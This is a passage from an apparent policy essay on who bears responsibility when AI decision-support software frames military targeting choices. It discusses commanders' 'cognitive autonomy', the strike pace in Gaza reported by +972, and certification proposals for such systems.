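Filler reports that the United States and several allies increasingly reject the idea that a person must be able to interrupt every machine decision. In their view, commanders exercise control by stating their intent and limiting in advance where a system may operate and what it may attack. This doctrine is mainly for autonomous weapons, but decision-support software is spreading too. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) reports that the US Army has received two of Palantir's Titan vehicles, military trucks with AI targeting software that works without a cloud connection. Little is publicly known about exactly what the software does.

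This approach needs an idea of autonomy that suits someone who never sees most individual targets. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* offers one, based on earlier work with Bradley Boyd. In this account, a commander's "cognitive autonomy" depends on control over how choices are framed and which end states the military seeks. A person can have plenty of control over actions without the decision being their own, if software has done the reasoning. A system that determines which options appear, and how many, can steer people towards choices they wouldn't otherwise have made.

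The officer with 20 seconds can approve or reject a name but lacks the autonomy on which the proposal bases accountability, because someone else has decided who appears on the list, what the screen shows and how quickly the next name arrives. The proposal also explains why adding a second reviewer may not help. The Stanford essay warns that human oversight may be illusory if people rely on the same inputs as the machine. Two officers who look at the same score would probably make the same mistake, while a single officer with an independent source might catch it.

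Still, a commander's autonomy can't consist only of control over the framing. A general could choose the threshold personally without understanding what a score of 70 means, and so lack the competence to use that control well. Commanders have always depended on staff officers to select the options they see, but even when others frame the choice, an experienced commander can still govern the decision by asking what the staff left out. Autonomy seems to depend on whether the commander can find out how others have framed the choice and insist on changes.

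Choosing the end state is not enough either. A commander who wants to "destroy the enemy's fighting force" could pursue that goal with a high threshold and long reviews or with a low threshold and hardly any reviews. The difference could be thousands of civilian deaths. The Stanford essay similarly warns that a process can drift towards results nobody wanted, and that people need to understand the reasons behind its outputs to correct it.

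In Gaza, no single person seems to have controlled how the choices were framed. According to TRT Haber's summary of the +972 investigation, the chief of staff told the cabinet two days into the war that the army had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. The army announced that it had hit 15,000 by the 35th day. That is about 430 a day, roughly three times the daily rate in the 51-day war of 2014. If the account of the meeting is right, pressure to strike faster came from the top of the government, while other people chose the training data and the threshold.

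A defender of the grounding claim could accept the Stanford definition and conclude that, because the officer had no control over the framing, the people higher up who set the pace and the threshold and chose the data should answer instead. Those people should answer, because their choices determined how many civilians would be on the list, and an inquiry that questioned only the officer could never explain why there were so many mistakes. But the officer should answer too, having helped to cause the death and having had a duty to guard against it. The officer is also the only person who can say what happened in those 20 seconds. If the order was to check nothing except the target's sex, an inquiry may need the officer's testimony to find out who gave it.

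Moving the whole duty upwards would also give commanders a reason to stay ignorant. On the grounding claim, a general who left the threshold to a contractor would have less to answer for, because the general would have less control over the framing. Military law takes the opposite approach. Woodcock emphasises that attackers have a duty to verify that a target is lawful and to take measures to protect civilians. That duty exists because civilians are entitled to protection, and it applies even if the software isn't designed to let people fulfil it. In that case, the army has a reason to slow the software down or stop using it.

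Filler adds a warning for commanders who would rather avoid such software. If a tightly constrained but less proven system is more precise than the slower, more predictable human process, a commander who knowingly chooses the human process accepts avoidable harm and has to answer for that too. A commander could meet both demands by using the software to find reasons against an attack, such as signs that a family has moved into a building since the last check, as well as reasons for one.

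Outsiders could question some of these choices before a war begins. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a certification process, mainly for autonomous weapons, that would make developers disclose their design choices before the military awards a contract. The military and Congress could then see where a system is reliable and how it is most likely to fail. Certification would also be useful for decision support, particularly for finding out what data a system relies on. But certification before purchase would not cover changes made during a war, such as officers lowering a threshold because they have aircraft to spare. The army would have to record every change to the threshold, including who ordered it and why, and an independent investigator would need access to the record.
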